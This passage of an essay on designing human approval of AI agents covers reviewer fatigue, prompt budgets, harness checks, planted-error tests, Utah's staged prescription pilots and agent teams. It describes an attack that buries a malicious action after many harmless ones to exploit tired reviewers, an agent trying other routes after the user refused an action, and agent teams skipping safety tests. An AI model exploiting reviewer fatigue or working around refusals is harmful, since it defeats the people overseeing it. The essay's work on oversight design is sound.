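There is better evidence that reviewers change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments on the code. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Improving models are an unlikely explanation, because the agents' changes did not get smaller and the rise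 followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. But reviewers may have learned to recognise sound work faster. The study did not plant errors, so it cannot show that they missed more mistakes.

The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from approving a command.

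The two positions have more in common than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents act freely within stated limits, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related changes into one review. They don't want more prompts about routine actions. A company that favours automated review could accept all of this.

The disagreement is mostly about the decisions that remain. Mitchell and colleagues would add friction to the important ones, for example by asking what evidence would change the user's mind. They would also have people take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI. These measures take time, and they acknowledge early evidence that users like such systems less.

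How approvals should be designed depends largely on whether people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Microsoft saw no sign of this when it tested fewer UAC prompts in 2009, though it measured this poorly. A better test would give one group many prompts and another group few, then plant the same harmful request late in everyone's session.

### A budget for prompts

Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls in a session and asks about 15.8% of them, the rate Amazon measured for Kiro. The user gets about 63 prompts. By the last one, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 in Turan's fatigue model has a reliability of

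r(63) = 1 − 0.02 · (63 − 25) = 0.24

If the agent asks about 2% of its calls instead, the user gets 8 prompts, all within capacity.

Averaged over all 63 prompts, the simulated reviewer catches about 76% of dangerous actions. The shorter list of 8 prompts is therefore safer only if it includes more than 76% of the dangerous actions on the full list, or if another safeguard stops the ones it leaves out.

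Real people may also catch far fewer dangerous actions at the start than the model assumes. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. At that rate, cutting the prompts to 8 would prevent the later decline but still let most dangerous actions through. Asking less often is not enough if the prompts remain hard to judge or easy to ignore.

Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue, which Turan simulated by placing one malicious action after a series of harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions produced 44 reviews, and the tired reviewer then approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, 50 harmless actions produced 13 reviews and the attack failed. At that rate, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack began to work. Both results assume that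 the system always sends the malicious action for review.

A prompt budget also needs a safe default for when it runs out. If the agent approved everything after the user had answered 8 prompts, an attacker could trigger 8 prompts and then act without approval. The agent should instead pause or continue only with work that a sandbox can contain.

### Which decisions to ask about

With so few prompts available, an agent should use them for its plan and for actions that are irreversible or affect other people. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) divides agents' actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse and how serious their consequences are. Reading and drafting rank near the bottom. Messages to customers are hard to reverse, and payments and regulatory filings are irreversible. Changing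 access permissions and creating new agents rank at the top because they increase what an agent can do later.

A designer could let the agent take lower-ranked actions without approval and require it to ask before higher-ranked ones. This is somewhat less safe when a low-ranked action is riskier than it looks. For example, Hsu and colleagues point out that reading becomes much riskier when the agent can see sensitive data.

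When an agent asks about its plan, the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

An agent may not do what its plan says. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. The harness should ask for approval again when the agent departs from the plan in an important way. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted this kind of check-in.

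Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence it. Before reading a coding agent's plan, for example, the user could list what the agent must not touch. This would also help automated reviewers, as it did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Writing the list takes the user a little time, and it doesn't protect anything the user forgets to include.

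### What the prompt should show

A prompt should list an action's effects, such as the files it will delete or the people it will message. Someone who sees only the command may have no basis for refusing, as in some incidents Zhong and colleagues collected. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

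To list a command's effects, the harness has to first run it in a sandbox or stage its changes. This takes time and computing power, and it doesn't work for every action. The harness can display the text of an email before sending it, but it can't show how another company's service will respond to a request.

The harness should compile the list from what it observes, because a description written by the agent can repeat mistakes in the agent's reasoning, and a hijacked agent can falsify it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw record of their actions.

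### Enforcing the check outside the model

The easiest way to add a check is to write "ask me before changing the database" in an instruction file that the model reads. But the model may not follow the instruction. The instruction can also disappear from the model's working memory when the harness shortens a long conversation. A quarter of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had lost progress after unexpected resets of this memory. A check in the harness avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the model remembering or following an instruction.

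*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent built this way. Hedwig's harness enforces firm rules, such as never changing files in a folder of live settings, and passes softer preferences to the language model as guidance. A small statistical model in the harness determines when to consult the user, based on factors such as the size of a change and how the user answered similar requests. Hedwig asks more often about similar actions after a refusal and less often after an approval. The user can withdraw a permission for one part of the project without resetting everything else.

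The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two short programming tasks involving 11 file changes. Hedwig learned from a simulated user's past decisions, while Claude Code received the same user's preferences as written instructions.

| Simulated user | Check-ins needed, according to an AI judge | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked about all 4, plus 2 others | Asked about 2 |
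| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Claude Code missed two changes that it had explicit instructions to raise. The test is far too small to give reliable rates, but it illustrates how enforcing checks in the harness can interrupt users unnecessarily, as happened four times to the permissive user.

An agent that learns from approvals, as Hedwig does, could relax its checks because the user has stopped reading them. In Hedwig's test, simulated users who approved at least 90% of requests got fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 93% to 97% of prompts, so an average user would meet that threshold. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. It would be safer to loosen checks only when the user asks, or after the user has caught planted errors.

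Refusals should also apply to a command's effect, not just to the command itself. A person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If the user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the harness should block every way of deleting it.

Some checks should also be outside the user's control, especially at work, where the employer bears most of the loss. Hsu and colleagues propose that a company's agent platform set a maximum level of autonomy. Administrators would disable prohibited actions in the software instead of relying on a written policy, and users who needed a higher limit would have to go through a defined approval process.

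Locks can block legitimate work and encourage people to work around them, as Zoom did with Safari's prompt. Administrators should therefore lock only a few high-risk actions and offer a quick way to request an exception.

### Testing whether people catch errors

Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its supervisors actually do. If a company requires approval for every important action but its records consistently show people approving by reflex, the agent is classed as largely autonomous. This prevents a company from claiming the safety of human approval when it shows people approval prompts but they don't review the actions.

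Reflexive approval is hard to recognise. In a draft paper, Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long people take to review proposals and how often they edit or reject them. Both measures can mislead, because even an attentive reviewer will find little to reject in a good agent's proposals. They also suggest planting incorrect requests to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same test, and would give a reviewer who misses an error a break, a different task or retraining.

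Measuring a detection rate with planted requests takes time. If someone catches 16 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 8 prompts per session and one planted request in every 50 prompts, planting 20 would take 125 sessions. A team of ten people who each run two sessions a day could do that in just over six working days, but this would measure the team's overall detection rate, not any one member's.

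The test uses up some of the attention it measures, and people who expect it may look for planted errors instead of real ones. It is also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge performance, and that people may start working to improve the score. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce the risk of employers judging individuals by them, but would make it harder to help a person who is struggling.

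### Loosening a check in stages

Companies sometimes have good reason to loosen a check as an agent proves reliable. To do this deliberately, they should state in advance what evidence they need, who will decide, and what would lead them to restore the check.

In October 2026, Utah approved a medical pilot that loosens physician review in stages. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

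The early stages can reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If one patient in 200 received a seriously wrong prescription, reviewers would have a 61% chance of seeing no such error in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none in the first 500. Reviewing decisions afterwards also means that a patient may already have started the treatment, which is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner.

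A weekly sample is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. Suppose a physician checks ten prescriptions a week and 5% of all prescriptions contain the same error. The error has a 40% chance of appearing in any one week's sample and an 87% chance of appearing at least once in four weeks.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow a written safety protocol. Any change needs the signatures of the company, the office and the state's licensing division, so Nolla cannot loosen the rules by itself. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot approve a pilot without the agency that regulates the industry.

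The agreement also expires twelve months after the launch, and the ordinary rules then return unless the parties extend it. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude its legal liability for harm caused by the system. Nolla benefits from a looser check, but this liability gives it a reason to keep the check working.

Utah set numerical targets for another pilot, which covers routine prescription renewals. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before they reach a pharmacy, and the target is for the physician to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000 requests, which a physician reviews afterwards, the target is 99%. The targets are clear and public, but they measure how often physicians approve the AI's answers, so a physician who approved everything unread would reach 100%. Having physicians decide before they see the AI's answer, or planting some wrong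 answers, would make the test much stronger.

It also matters who does the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic's AI had generally agreed with physicians during the first five months of an earlier pilot. But the sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if they agree with its AI. Mitchell and colleagues advise against having people supervise a system if they gain from approving its output. Utah's AI office has started an independent review, and the pilot was still in its first stage when the article appeared.

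Hsu and colleagues propose assurances that expire after a set period, or can end sooner after certain listed changes, such as a new model, more powerful tools or the removal of a safeguard. A software team could use a similar list to decide when to restore approvals for an agent that updates a database. People would have to approve each of the agent's first 100 changes. If reviewers caught enough planted errors and found few real ones, the head of operations could then have them review weekly samples instead. After an unrequested deletion or a switch to a new model, people would again have to approve every change. The disadvantage is that the team would have to repeat the testing often, because AI companies frequently update their models.

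### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of Claude agents often checked less than a single agent did, though a company that uses several agents might expect them to check each other.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

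With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone or from how the team did on another task.

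Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the results of the news task less well. The nurses who checked medicines in pairs may have had a similar problem.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent was responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. These teams matched or came close to the single agent in most tests.

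The study's result is a warning for GitHub projects that count an AI reviewer's approval, because adding another agent may not add an effective check unless that agent is responsible for the whole result. A safety lead also has drawbacks, since it uses more computing power and the team may rely too much on its judgement. The study tested only Claude models.

Permissions need to cover a team of agents as a whole. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a payment and a third that submits it. None of them could make the payment alone. A person who approved each step separately might never see the complete transaction, so the approval prompt should show all of it before the third agent submits the payment.

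### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

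These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent does not become high-risk just because it can delete files, though it could if an employer used it to select staff.

Article 14 lets designers choose how people will oversee a system and sets no minimum detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for barely addressing whether people can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision. Someone with an approval button can stop an action but may lack the time or information to recognise that they should.

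Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.
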